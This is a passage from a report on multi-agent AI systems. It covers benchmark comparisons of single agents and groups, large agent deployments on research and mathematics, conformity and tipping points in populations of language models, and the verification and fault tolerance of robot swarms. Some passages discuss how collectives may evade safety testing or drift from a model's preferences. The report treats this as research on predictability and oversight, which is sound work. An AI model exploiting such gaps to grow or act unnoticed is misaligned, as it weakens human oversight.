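- Independent agents worked separately, and the system joined their answers together without comparing them or holding a vote.
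- Decentralised agents debated with one another until they reached a consensus.
- Centralised groups had a lead agent that divided the work and checked the results.
- Hybrid groups had a lead agent but also let the helpers talk to one another.

One model became unavailable partway through, which left 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement. Every arrangement had the same tools and instructions. To match computing power between the groups and the single agent, the team gave each group member fewer steps and let the single agent reason for more rounds. The budget averaged 4,800 tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt.

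The table gives results for five of the six task sets. The changes are relative to the single agent, so the centralised groups' 81% gain in finance means that their success rate was 63%, compared with 35% for the single agent.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +75% | +81% |
| Finding information on websites | 32% | −35% | +9% | 0% |
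| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | +6% | −1% |
| Software repairs | 52% | −15% | −5% | −3% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −42% | −50% |

On the sixth set, which involved working at a computer's command line, independent agents did 2% better than a single agent and centralised groups did 19% worse. Across all the tasks and arrangements, groups did 0.3% worse on average than a single agent.

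The transcripts help explain the extremes. When a group assesses a merger, one agent can study news about regulation while another reads company filings and a third considers the effect on operations. A single agent tended to search one source after another and cover less of the subject. To craft a wall in Minecraft, however, an agent only has to look up the recipe, move six blocks of stone into place and craft the wall. A centralised group assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate helpers, although only the crafting needed doing, and messages about the other two jobs used up part of the budget.

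Kim and colleagues also report that groups rarely helped once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This threshold correctly predicted whether groups would help in 15 of 16 cases on software repairs and command-line tasks. The paper calls the pattern its most robust finding, but the link between a single agent's success rate and the benefit of extra agents did not hold up in its strictest statistical test. That test did support the finding that groups do better on tasks where single agents do better. If the threshold does hold, groups will lose their advantage on today's tasks as single agents improve, though harder tasks may replace those tasks.

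The token budgets may not have matched exactly either. The paper reports that single agents achieved about three times as many successes per thousand tokens as centralised groups, even though their success rates were almost equal. If that is right, they could not have used the same number of tokens. If the groups used more, their gains in finance are less impressive and their losses in Minecraft are worse.

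### How errors spread

The same study measured how much extra work coordination failures caused. It calls this "error amplification" and sets the single agent's value at 1.

| Arrangement | Average turns per task | Error amplification | Errors caused by poor coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 1.0 | none |
| Independent | 11.4 | 17.2 | 0% |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 7.8 | 3.2% |
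| Centralised | 27.7 | 4.4 | 1.8% |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 5.1 | 12.4% |

A lead agent that checks its helpers' work can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer, and debaters can challenge one another. Independent agents have neither check. Centralised groups, which have a lead agent, also left out needed information less often than single agents did. Hybrid groups had both checks, but their complicated procedures led to more misunderstandings.

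Independent agents failed 63% of the time, compared with 53% for single agents, a ratio of about 1.2, so the figure of 17.2 does not mean that they gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other measures of coordination, error amplification did not significantly predict success. The independent groups never voted, so the study provides no evidence about how well voting limits errors. It does suggest that a group with a checker is more reliable than one without, and that the checker need not be a lead agent.

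### When more agents stop helping

Conversation takes many more turns as a group grows. A formula that Kim and colleagues fitted to their results implies about 24 turns for three agents and about 69 for six. With a fixed budget, this leaves each agent little for its own reasoning.

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of one to eight copies of the same model working together. The copies had different personalities and areas of expertise, and spoke in turn for three rounds. Each read everything said so far, and the first speaker gave the final answer. Adding copies of a small model only lowered accuracy, while adding copies of a larger model often raised it up to a point and then lowered it.

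To test whether longer conversations caused the decline by overloading the models, the team added filler text so that every group had the same amount to read. The pattern remained. In abstract algebra, one model's accuracy rose from 61% with two agents to 73% with four, then fell to 65% with eight. But each figure comes from 17 questions asked three times, so the fall after the peak amounts to four answers out of 51. A debate format reached slightly higher peaks, but its accuracy in algebra dropped from 75% with five agents to 50% with six. The study used models from 2024, and newer ones may handle discussions among many agents better.

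Some groups may not need separate agents. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Li (2026) turned each member's role into a "skill", a set of instructions that one agent can follow when needed. For example, a group that solved mathematics problems had one agent to break up the problem, one to calculate and one to check. The single agent did all three jobs in one response.

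On three sets of tasks, the single agent used 54% fewer tokens than the group on average, and its accuracy was between two points lower and four points higher. The saving came mostly from not repeating the question and earlier work to each new agent. One of the three comparisons is weak because it checked only whether code was valid Python, not whether it worked correctly.

A single agent can replace a group when the group's members use the same model, see the same information and can take turns. It cannot reproduce independent attempts, because its first attempt influences its second. It also cannot reproduce a debate between real opponents or a group whose members hold private information.

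A single agent also struggles when it has too many skills to choose from. In Li's tests with two older OpenAI models, the agent picked the right skill more than 90% of the time from a list of 20, but only about 20% of the time from a list of 200. Many of the errors occurred because skills had similar descriptions. Having the agent choose a category first, then a skill within it, restored much of the accuracy. Dividing a large set of jobs among several agents could also help, because each agent would have a shorter list of skills.

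### A research team with a lead agent

*How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a group of agents that Anthropic built for research questions that require a lot of searching. A lead agent plans the search and creates helpers, often three to five at a time. Each helper has its own context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once, and sends back a summary. The lead agent then decides whether to search further or write the answer.

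A group of agents with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the helpers outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal test in 2025. One task was to list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The group divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one company at a time, and failed.

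Early versions managed their helpers badly. Some created 50 helpers for a simple question. In one case, the lead agent gave vague instructions about the semiconductor shortage, and two helpers both researched current supply chains while another studied the car industry's 2021 shortage. The developers added detailed instructions on how to divide the work and how many helpers to use for each kind of question.

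The group used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as many, so the 90.2% gain came with nearly four times a single agent's usual token use. On BrowseComp, a separate test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that such groups "work mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". It considered them a poor fit for most coding at the time because the parts of a program depend on one another.

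### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest success so far is in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how the company organised the agents.

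The agents worked in groups and could message only others in their group. Staff gave the groups different versions of the problem, so some tried to prove that flows always stay smooth while others looked for a breakdown. Early in the effort, nearly 100 agents solved a similar problem about fluids without viscosity (internal friction) in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Staff later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

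A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model spent 17 more hours translating it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output. That is one message for every 48,000 tokens, so the agents did a lot of reasoning between messages.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the millions of dollars. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems in the effort would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million.

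OpenAI does not mention a lead agent within the groups, but the effort as a whole was not decentralised, because people chose the problems, moved the agents and decided when to share ideas. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes OpenAI's mathematicians as directing the agents.

The credit is in dispute. OpenAI began the project after hearing a rumour that it later connected to Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. The two had solved a related problem. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work. It cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

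### Computing power, parallel work and interaction

Neither deployment shows how much the agents gained from interacting. Anthropic's group used more tokens than the single agent, and OpenAI has not published a comparison with 10,000 agents working in isolation. A single agent writing 100 tokens per second would need about 41 years to produce 130 billion tokens. Running many agents at once made the result possible within days, but the agents might have found it without most of their messages. The strongest evidence that sharing helped is that the Navier–Stokes agents received the earlier solution, though staff arranged that exchange.

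The study by Kim and colleagues comes closer to separating these effects. In finance, independent agents achieved a gain of 57% without any contact, about 70% of the gain from a centralised group. Most of the benefit seems to have come from exploring several directions at once, and the rest from interaction. In all five rows of the study's results table, both decentralised and centralised groups did better than independent agents. This includes the Minecraft tasks, where every group did worse than a single agent because the work was split up, and communication recovered some of the loss.

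This comparison probably overstates the benefit of interaction, since a simple vote might have helped the independent agents too. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work by Smit and others in which debate did not reliably beat asking one model several times and taking its most common answer. A better test would give the same number of tokens to a single agent, isolated agents that vote, and a group that communicates.

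The results on research and finance are encouraging for Drexler's view that divided systems can compete with unified agents. The losses in Minecraft support Ngo's objection that many tasks are hard to divide. Neither set of results supports the premise that each part of the system is limited, and teams of language models do not meet that premise. The best-performing groups in finance also relied on a lead agent, the kind of overseer that Ngo considers most dangerous.

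The evidence also partly supports the view that collectives are harder to keep safe. If a group can finish in days what would take one agent decades, a test of a single agent over a few hours will underestimate what the group can do. But the Navier–Stokes agents ran on one company's model under its staff's supervision, whereas Tomašev and colleagues expect general ability to come from a patchwork of specialised agents with different owners. Communication also takes a lot of resources, which makes such a network less likely to grow large unnoticed, at least until messages require fewer.

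Li found that one model could play every role in a small group with little loss of accuracy, which fits the view that the difference between single minds and collectives is exaggerated. That view is less convincing when agents need to make independent attempts or hold private information, because some information must then be hidden from each agent, and one model working in a single conversation has access to everything in it.

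## Whether a collective's behaviour can be predicted from its parts

The three views of collectives imply different answers to this question. If collectives of limited parts are safer, people who inspect every part should know a good deal about the whole before they switch it on. Drexler's view requires less predictability. He expects services to interact in harmful ways and developers to learn from the failures, which they can do only if similar designs fail in similar ways. If collectives are harder to keep safe, tests of individual agents should be a poor guide to the group. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) take this position in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, writing that interactions make groups of language models harder to anticipate than a single model. If the contrast with single minds is overdrawn, collectives and single minds should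 be about equally hard to predict, and knowledge of human groups should help predict groups of language models.

Some collectives with very simple parts are unpredictable in principle, but the average behaviour of a large group is often easier to predict than that of any one member.

### Simple rules that can compute anything

Older cellular automata work like neural ones, but each cell has only a few possible states and a person writes the shared rule as a short list. In the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, a cell is either alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell survives if two or three neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Small patterns called gliders travel across the grid and can carry signals, which other patterns combine as logic gates do in a computer chip. Given enough space, some starting patterns in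 Life can carry out any computation a computer can.

Rule 110 is even simpler. Its cells form a line, and each holds a 0 or a 1. A 1 stays a 1 unless both its neighbours are 1s, and a 0 becomes a 1 if the neighbour on its right is a 1. In 2004 Matthew Cook published a proof that this rule can also carry out any computation.

This ability, known as universality, limits prediction. Suppose someone builds a Life pattern that runs a program and releases a stream of gliders if the program ever stops. Predicting whether the gliders will appear means predicting whether the program will stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program, so no method can predict what every pattern in Life will eventually do, even though the rule for each cell fits in a sentence.

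Kari (1994) proved a broader result about the rules themselves. It concerns an automaton's long-run states, the arrangements of cells that it can still produce after any number of steps, however large. For any property of these states that some automata have and others do not, no program can take an arbitrary rule and always decide correctly whether the automaton has that property. One such property is that the grid always ends up in the same arrangement, such as all cells blank.

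The same result holds when rare cases are ignored. Delacourt proved it for arrangements that occur often in the long run in *Rice’s Theorem for µ-Limit Sets of Cellular Automata*, and *Rice’s theorem for generic limit sets of cellular automata* (2021) extends it to another definition of typical behaviour.

### What the proofs leave open

Kari's theorem rules out a single method that works for every rule, but it is still possible to prove things about a particular rule. The team that built the thousand-robot swarm at Harvard, for example, proved that its robots' behaviours produce the right shape. Engineers choose the rules their systems follow, so they can use only rules they know how to analyse.

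The theorem also doesn't cover questions about a fixed number of steps, which a simulation can answer. It adapts Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about ordinary programs, which doesn't cover questions such as whether a program accepts some input within 100 steps, according to computer science notes from Swarthmore. Someone who wants to know what a swarm will do in the next hour can simulate that hour if they know the starting positions and small errors in them don't grow too quickly.

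The proofs also assume an unlimited grid. A finite grid has a finite number of arrangements, so under a fixed rule it must eventually repeat one, and a long enough simulation would show everything it can do. But even a 10 by 10 grid of two-state cells has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ arrangements. Engineers can use model checking, which examines every possible situation, only on small models of a swarm.

Undecidability gives no reason to prefer a monolithic model to a collective, because Rice's theorem applies to any universal system, including a single language-model agent that can write and run programs with unlimited memory. The results do undermine one argument for collectives, that a whole made of simple parts must be simple.

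### Why large numbers help, and when they do not

Suppose each of 100 ants has an even chance of leaving the nest in the next minute, independently of the others. On average, 50 will leave. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how far results fall from their average, is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 ants, or 10% of the average. For 10,000 ants, the average is 5,000 and the standard deviation is 50, or 1%. When the parts are independent, this percentage shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of parts.

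If a group is large enough, a forecaster can work only with averages and ignore what each individual does. A model built this way is called a mean-field model. One example is an equation for honeybees that tracked the share of scouts committed to each nest site.

Independence is the weak point. Suppose that the ants respond to the same weather and to one another, so that any two ants' decisions have a correlation of 0.1. For N ants, the relative fluctuation becomes:

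√(0.1 + 0.9 / N)

The relative fluctuation is 33% for 100 ants and still 32% for 10,000, so adding ants barely reduces it. Hubs, members that influence many others, have a similar effect. If half of a group of 10,000 copy one member's choice, that choice moves 5,000 of them at once, and the relative fluctuation is about 50%.

Averages also mislead near a tipping point, where a small difference has a large effect on the outcome. For example, Argentine ant traffic averaged across colonies is split evenly between two equal branches, though hardly any individual colony splits its traffic that way.

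Groups of language models are likely to be strongly coupled, because the agents often run on the same model and read one another's messages. Averages could still be useful if researchers measured how strong the coupling is.

### Language models that follow the majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families in *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (Science Advances, 2026). In each group, half the agents began with one arbitrary option and half with the other. The program then picked one agent at random, showed it a list of everyone else's current choices and asked which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and received no reward for agreeing. According to an earlier version of the paper, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), the options were usually the letters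 k and z. The program randomly swapped the letters to offset most models' slight preference for one label over another. When the options were "Yes" and "No", the models preferred "Yes" too strongly for swapping to remove the bias.

In this setting, the chance that an agent chooses an option is roughly:

(1 + tanh(b × m)) / 2

Here m is the option's lead, its share of the group minus the other option's share. If 35 agents out of 50 support it, m is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. The function tanh rises in an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. The number b, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If b is zero, each agent is equally likely to choose either option.

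Suppose 35 of 50 agents support option k. If b is 1.5, the next agent chooses k with probability 0.77. This is higher than k's current share of 0.70, so k's lead tends to grow. If b is 0.8, the probability is 0.65, so the lead tends to shrink.

The formula also shows where the group will settle on average. If a choice of k counts as 1 and a choice of z as −1, the average choice is tanh(b × m). The lead stays steady only when it equals the average choice that it produces:

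m = tanh(b × m)

The table follows a lead of 0.40 on the assumption that all the agents choose again at the same time.

| Round | Lead if b = 0.8 | Lead if b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| Eventually | 0 | 0.86 |

For b = 0.8, zero is the only solution, so every lead fades. For b = 1.5, the group settles near 0.86, with about 93% of agents on one side. An even split also solves the equation in this case, but the slightest imbalance moves the group away from it. The switch from fading leads to lasting majorities happens at b = 1. Physicists use the same equation for magnets, where atoms tend to line up with each other. Like the formula for ants at a fork, it predicts how lopsided the group will become but not which side will win.

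Random fluctuations can carry a finite group from a large majority to complete agreement. This happens quickly only if b is greater than about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, a threshold of 1.7 for 30 agents, 2.2 for 80 and 3.5 for 1,000. In most models b falls as the group grows, so beyond a certain size complete agreement would take impractically long. That limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports a limit of around 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet could still agree at 1,000, the largest size tested.

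All these models date from 2024 or earlier. The limit rose steeply with a model's score on a general knowledge test, so current models may agree in much larger groups. De Marzo told Öz that every model followed the same law, but the earlier version of the paper reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo did not fit the curve and leaned somewhat against small majorities.

Each agent in these groups saw everyone's choice, so the groups were not swarms in the strict sense. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026) uses a setup closer to a swarm, with agents on a grid where each sees only its four nearest neighbours. The method still separated conformity from built-in preference in three small open models, though the balance between the two differed from model to model.

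### Preferences and history

Real choices are rarely between meaningless letters. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, such as globalism and nationalism. They added a number h to the formula for the model's preference between the two options:

(1 + tanh(b × (m + h))) / 2

If the preference is strong enough, the group ends on the preferred side wherever it starts, but if it is weaker, a group that starts with a large majority for the other side can stay there. For b = 1.5, the threshold is an h of about 0.14, which is equivalent to the pull of a 57–43 majority. A preference weaker than that may not bring the group back.

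The team checked the calculation by starting groups with about 95% of agents on the side the model did not prefer. The dividing line correctly separated the opinion pairs on which groups returned to the preferred side from those on which they did not. For one model, Gemma 3 27B, groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the pairs. "Misalignment" in the study's title means that a group departs from its usual preference, which need not be harmful.

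On such questions, predicting what a group will do also requires knowing its history. In one run, the researchers added 35 agents with fixed opinions to a group of 50, and the group changed sides. The group did not change back when they removed the 35, although no agent remembered them. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 fixed agents had only a temporary effect. Across the models, the number of fixed agents needed to tip a group was close to the number calculated from b and h.

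The calculation assumes that every agent's opinion is equally visible. De Marzo and colleagues note that agents respond to the opinions they see, so a minority that posts more than its share can have as much influence as a larger one. A forecaster who counted only members, and not their messages, would then underestimate the minority's influence.

### Conventions that no single agent favours

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) paired two of 24 agents at random at each step and had each choose a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent had a record of its last five encounters, but its instructions did not mention a wider group. With three of the four models, the whole group was using one letter by about the 15th round. Groups of up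 to 200 agents also reached agreement.

Some letters won more often than others. In some cases individual agents already preferred those letters, but a bias could also develop in groups whose members had none. Given the letters Q and M and no history, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with chance. The bias appeared only after a few encounters. An agent that had failed to match twice, and whose latest partner had chosen M, chose M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. This gave M a small advantage, which later encounters reinforced.

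The researchers then added agents that always used the letter the group had not adopted. The share needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group was using. The 2% figure was a single agent in a group of 48. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents sometimes abandoned the weaker letter without any added agents. An earlier experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%. Groups of these models therefore had tipping points, as human groups do, but the human threshold was a poor guide to where they would be.

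Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the agents may only be repeating what their models learned about such games in training. They showed the rules to 14 models. Most recognised a coordination game and knew that the best move after a match is to repeat it, and many also predicted that the game would end in agreement. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that an agent cannot work out which letter to choose from this knowledge. They added that agents following a memorised strategy would keep an established convention, not give it up to a minority. The objection is partly convincing as an explanation of the agreement itself, which the points encouraged. It is much less convincing as an explanation of why a group would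 favour M over Q when its members, tested alone, did not.

### Testing agents in the situations a group creates

If bias appears only after an agent has a history, a forecaster can test agents that have one. Flint and colleagues did this with four models and 11 pairs of words. With two words and a memory of five encounters, an agent's memory has only 1,365 possible states. The team recorded how likely a single agent was to choose each word in each state. After checking that simulations based on these probabilities closely matched runs with language models in smaller groups, they simulated groups too large to run with the models themselves. They also built a mean-field model that tracks the share of agents in each memory state.

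The result becomes more certain as the group grows. Individual GPT-4o agents had no preference between "White" and "African", but larger groups of them were more likely to settle on "African".

| Agents in the group | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A few early accidents can decide the outcome in a small group, but in a large one they average out and a slight asymmetry in how agents respond to their histories decides it instead. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Ants at a fork with two equal branches have no such asymmetry, so a bigger colony is no easier to predict.

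An agent's first choice often did not predict the group's. Llama agents tested alone preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". The mean-field model also explained why large groups of Llama agents failed to agree on two of the word pairs, including "old" and "young". In these cases, the group's behaviour could be predicted from its individual agents, but only from how they responded to the situations the group would put them in.

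A complete list of those responses is possible only for very simple tasks. With ten words instead of two, the number of possible memories of five encounters rises to 10 billion. No such list is possible for agents that write freely to one another. The team tried a version in which agents gave brief reasons for their choices, and larger groups still became more biased. The cost of running this version limited how much they could test.

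Predictions based on a simpler measurement can be badly wrong if the measurement leaves out the group. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Agents gave opinions on a scale from 0 to 100 after seeing one neighbour's number. When the neighbour's number rose by 10 points, DeepSeek's answer rose by 4.3 and Claude's by 1.5, so DeepSeek agents seemed more likely to reach agreement. But in written discussions among six agents, Claude agents finished with a spread of 3 points and GPT-5.5 agents with 4.6, while groups of the other three models, including DeepSeek, finished with spreads of 59 to 76.

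Yang got much better forecasts by measuring how far an agent's opinion moved after it read the written opinions of a whole group. Across 16 models, this measure had a correlation of −0.70 with the final spread, so groups whose members moved further usually ended closer together. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) similarly found, using a different task and one small model, that records of a group's ordinary interactions could forecast its later average behaviour better than tests of an isolated agent.

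The answer a group agrees on also depends on the subject. On debatable claims, such as those about remote work, Yang's groups ended near the average of their starting opinions. On settled facts, groups of some models moved towards the model's own answer. When estimating how much of the Earth is covered by water, Qwen groups reached the model's own figure of 71% whether they started at 15% or 90%, while Gemini and DeepSeek groups stayed near their starting average.

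### Which features can be forecast

Forecasts have worked best for averages and for the final outcome of simple choices. Each requires different data.

| Feature of the group | Data needed | Main reason a forecast fails |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of many nearly independent parts | Average and variation of one part | Shared influences or hubs |
| Size of the final majority | How agents respond to majorities of different sizes | The response changes as the group grows |
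| Which option wins | Agents' preferences after realistic histories, and the group's starting state | Small groups or evenly matched options leave it to chance |
| Number of committed agents that can tip the group | Strength of conformity and preference, and the group's current state | Some agents are more visible than others |
| Long-run behaviour under any rule whatever | None is sufficient | Undecidability |

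A forecaster can know exactly how each agent in a swarm behaves if the agents follow hand-written rules, although Conway's Game of Life shows that this does not make every swarm predictable. If the agents are language models, the forecaster can only sample their responses, and the situation that matters may not be among those sampled.

The evidence on language models supports the warning that testing one agent alone can mislead, but not the stronger claim that groups are unpredictable. Nearly all of it comes from identical agents that repeatedly make choices or give ratings on a fixed scale. The methods used in these studies do not yet extend to agents that write software together, whose possible actions nobody can list in advance. Even for simple choices, a successful trial with ten agents is weak evidence about a thousand, because the majority's influence can weaken as the group grows and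 the favoured option can change. Developers who plan to enlarge a group need to measure its members' responses again at the new size.

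## How robot swarms are tested and how they fail

Engineers have studied the safety of robot swarms for about two decades, longer than that of any other artificial collective. Their research provides evidence on whether testing the parts gives people confidence in the whole and whether the failure of one part does little damage, two premises of the safety case for collectives. Most of this research concerns robots with hand-written rules, which should be the easiest case.

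### Rules for the group, code for the robot

Suppose a swarm of robots runs the cloakroom at a concert. A sensible safety rule is that fewer than 10% of the robots may stand still outside the delivery area at any time, because stationary robots could block people's way. No robot can follow this rule by itself, since none knows what all the others are doing. An engineer must write code for one robot and then show that a swarm of robots running that code will satisfy the rule.

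Ordinary certification does not cover this step. As Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, point out, international standards for industrial and service robots deal with each robot's safety but not with hazards that arise when many robots interact. AERoS is their proposed process for filling the gap, adapted from guidance on machine learning. It has six stages:

1. Engineers identify hazards to the whole swarm, such as a blocked exit, and describe where the swarm will work, what each robot can sense and how many robots there will be.
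2. They turn the hazards into measurable requirements for normal operation, operation with faults and the worst acceptable case. In the cloakroom, for example, robots within 3 metres of a guest must stay below 0.25 metres per second. If half the robots have motor faults, the number standing still may rise by less than 10%.
3. They decide what data to use in design and testing. Tests must give equal attention to each environment, and robots may use only information they could really obtain, such as messages from within 5 metres.
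4. They choose a rule for the individual robot, by hand or with an automatic search, and test whether it produces the desired group behaviour.
5. They check that behaviour against each requirement, using a method that suits it. Physical tests or simulations suit a faulty wheel, which is hard to describe mathematically, while a formal model suits the share of robots standing still.
6. They install the program on real robots, record how real conditions may differ from the tests, and try the swarm in a controlled space where they can shut all of it down.

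Each stage adds evidence to a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use. When engineers find a problem, they return to an earlier stage. Before they write the robot's code, they must state what the group has to do, but they still have to find code that achieves it in stage 4, largely by trial and error.

### The cloakroom and the fire exit

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, tested five cloakroom robots in an arena 3.7 metres square. The robots wandered at random until they found one of three carriers, then lifted it and took it to a deposit area. The team required that no robot ever enter a red zone in front of the fire exit, and that no more than one enter the amber zone around it. They also applied the 10% limit on stationary robots, which allows none in a group of five.

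The researchers first ran 1,000 trials of the swarm in a simple simulation and 10 in a detailed one that included friction and collisions. Each trial lasted 200 seconds. They used the results to build a formal model that tracked the share of robots in each of six states, such as searching or avoiding an obstacle, rather than individual robots. A program then checked about 55 properties of the model. Finally, the researchers ran five trials with real robots, which they tracked with cameras.

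All the methods showed that the swarm broke the fire-exit rule. In the formal model, a robot was in the red zone at 14 of 200 time steps with data from the simple simulation, and at 46 of 200 with data from the detailed one. The real robots did worse:

| Situation | Detailed simulation, average time | Real robots, average time |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
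| One robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the formal model used data from the simulations and so was not an independent check on them. The violation was also easy to find, since the robots moved at random and could not recognise the exit. The team suggests placing a radio beacon there.

The differences matter more for safety. Simulation revealed the fault, but the detailed simulation underestimated how long two or more robots spent in the amber zone by a factor of four. Some of that gap may be chance, as there were only five real trials and the cameras sometimes lost a robot, once for almost 23 seconds.

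The checks also revealed a problem nobody had asked about, which was that robots in the simple simulation spent more time avoiding one another than working. This could bring the swarm to a standstill. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) reviews a similar combination of methods for teams of people and robots, and lists scaling it beyond narrowly defined tasks as an open problem.

### Checking every case

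Even 1,000 simulations can miss a rare failure. Model checking avoids this by examining every situation that a model of the system can reach. If a situation breaks a rule, the model checker can print the steps that led to it. In the cloakroom model, for example, it found a sequence of steps that put a robot in the red zone by the 11th time step.

Swarms are hard to verify because each added robot multiplies the number of possible states. A robot on a grid of 25 squares, facing one of four directions, can be in 100 states. Two robots have 100 × 100, or 10,000, joint states, and ten have 10²⁰. Kouvaros and Lomuscio checked a real swarm program on such a grid in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (2015). The check took 15 seconds for three robots and 197 seconds for five, and ran out of time for seven.

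The program was the alpha algorithm, which keeps robots together using only short-range radio. A robot that loses contact with its neighbours turns round, and once it regains contact it makes a random turn and carries on. The rule to check was that no robot loses contact permanently. It held for two robots but failed for three. If two robots set off east and the third goes west, the third turns round to follow them, but they all move at the same speed, so it never catches up.

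To find out whether more robots would solve the problem, Kouvaros and Lomuscio used parameterised verification, which tries to answer a question for every swarm size at once. Because the robots are identical, their method can follow one or a few exactly and record only which states the others occupy, not how many robots are in each. If a rule holds in this simplified model, it holds for a swarm of any size.

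If the rule fails in the simplified model, the result is inconclusive, because that model also allows some behaviour that no real swarm could produce. The program then looks for a cutoff, a swarm size whose result also holds for every larger swarm. For the alpha algorithm the cutoff was three, so the rule fails with a thousand robots just as it does with three. This is an exception, because a large group's behaviour is usually hard to predict from a small one's.

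The method is limited because some swarms have no cutoff, and the search for one may never end. The model of the alpha algorithm also left out collision avoidance. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano extended the method to robots that act partly by chance. No procedure can answer every question about such swarms, but theirs worked on several examples.

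A proof also depends on its starting conditions. In *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio later assumed that at least one robot set off in each of the four directions. They then made some robots take wrong headings, overlook neighbours or get stuck in the wrong mode. The working robots always regained contact if one robot in four was faulty, whatever the swarm's size, but not always if one in three was.

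### Why a dead robot does less harm than a broken one

Tolerating one faulty robot in four fits the common belief that swarms are naturally robust. In *Safety in Numbers*, Winfield and Nembrini (2005) examined that belief for a swarm that moves towards a beacon and surrounds it, a behaviour that might one day be used to contain oil spills. They considered how six kinds of fault in a few robots would affect five group behaviours. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect, 9 had minor effects and 6 had serious effects.

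Total failure of a robot was the least harmful fault, because the others steer around it like any other obstacle. A robot whose motors fail while its radio still works is much worse, because its neighbours treat it as a member of the group and try to stay near it, which can hold the whole swarm in place.

Winfield and Nembrini turned this into a simple formula. If p is the chance that a robot becomes an anchor, q is the chance that it dies, and one anchor is enough to stop the swarm, then the chance that a swarm of N robots works is:

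(1 − p)ᴺ − qᴺ

The first term is the chance that there are no anchors, and the second is the chance that every robot is dead. With p at 0.001 and q at 0.1, the result is 99.6% for 3 robots, 99.0% for 10 and 90.5% for 100. Adding robots makes it less likely that all of them die, but each one is also another possible anchor. The formula gives values that are too low, since a swarm can sometimes pull free of an anchor.

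In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield measured how long that takes. They had ten small robots move towards an infrared beacon, a task that needs at least five robots, and disabled one or two along the way.

| Failure | Average time to leave the failed robots behind |
|---|---|
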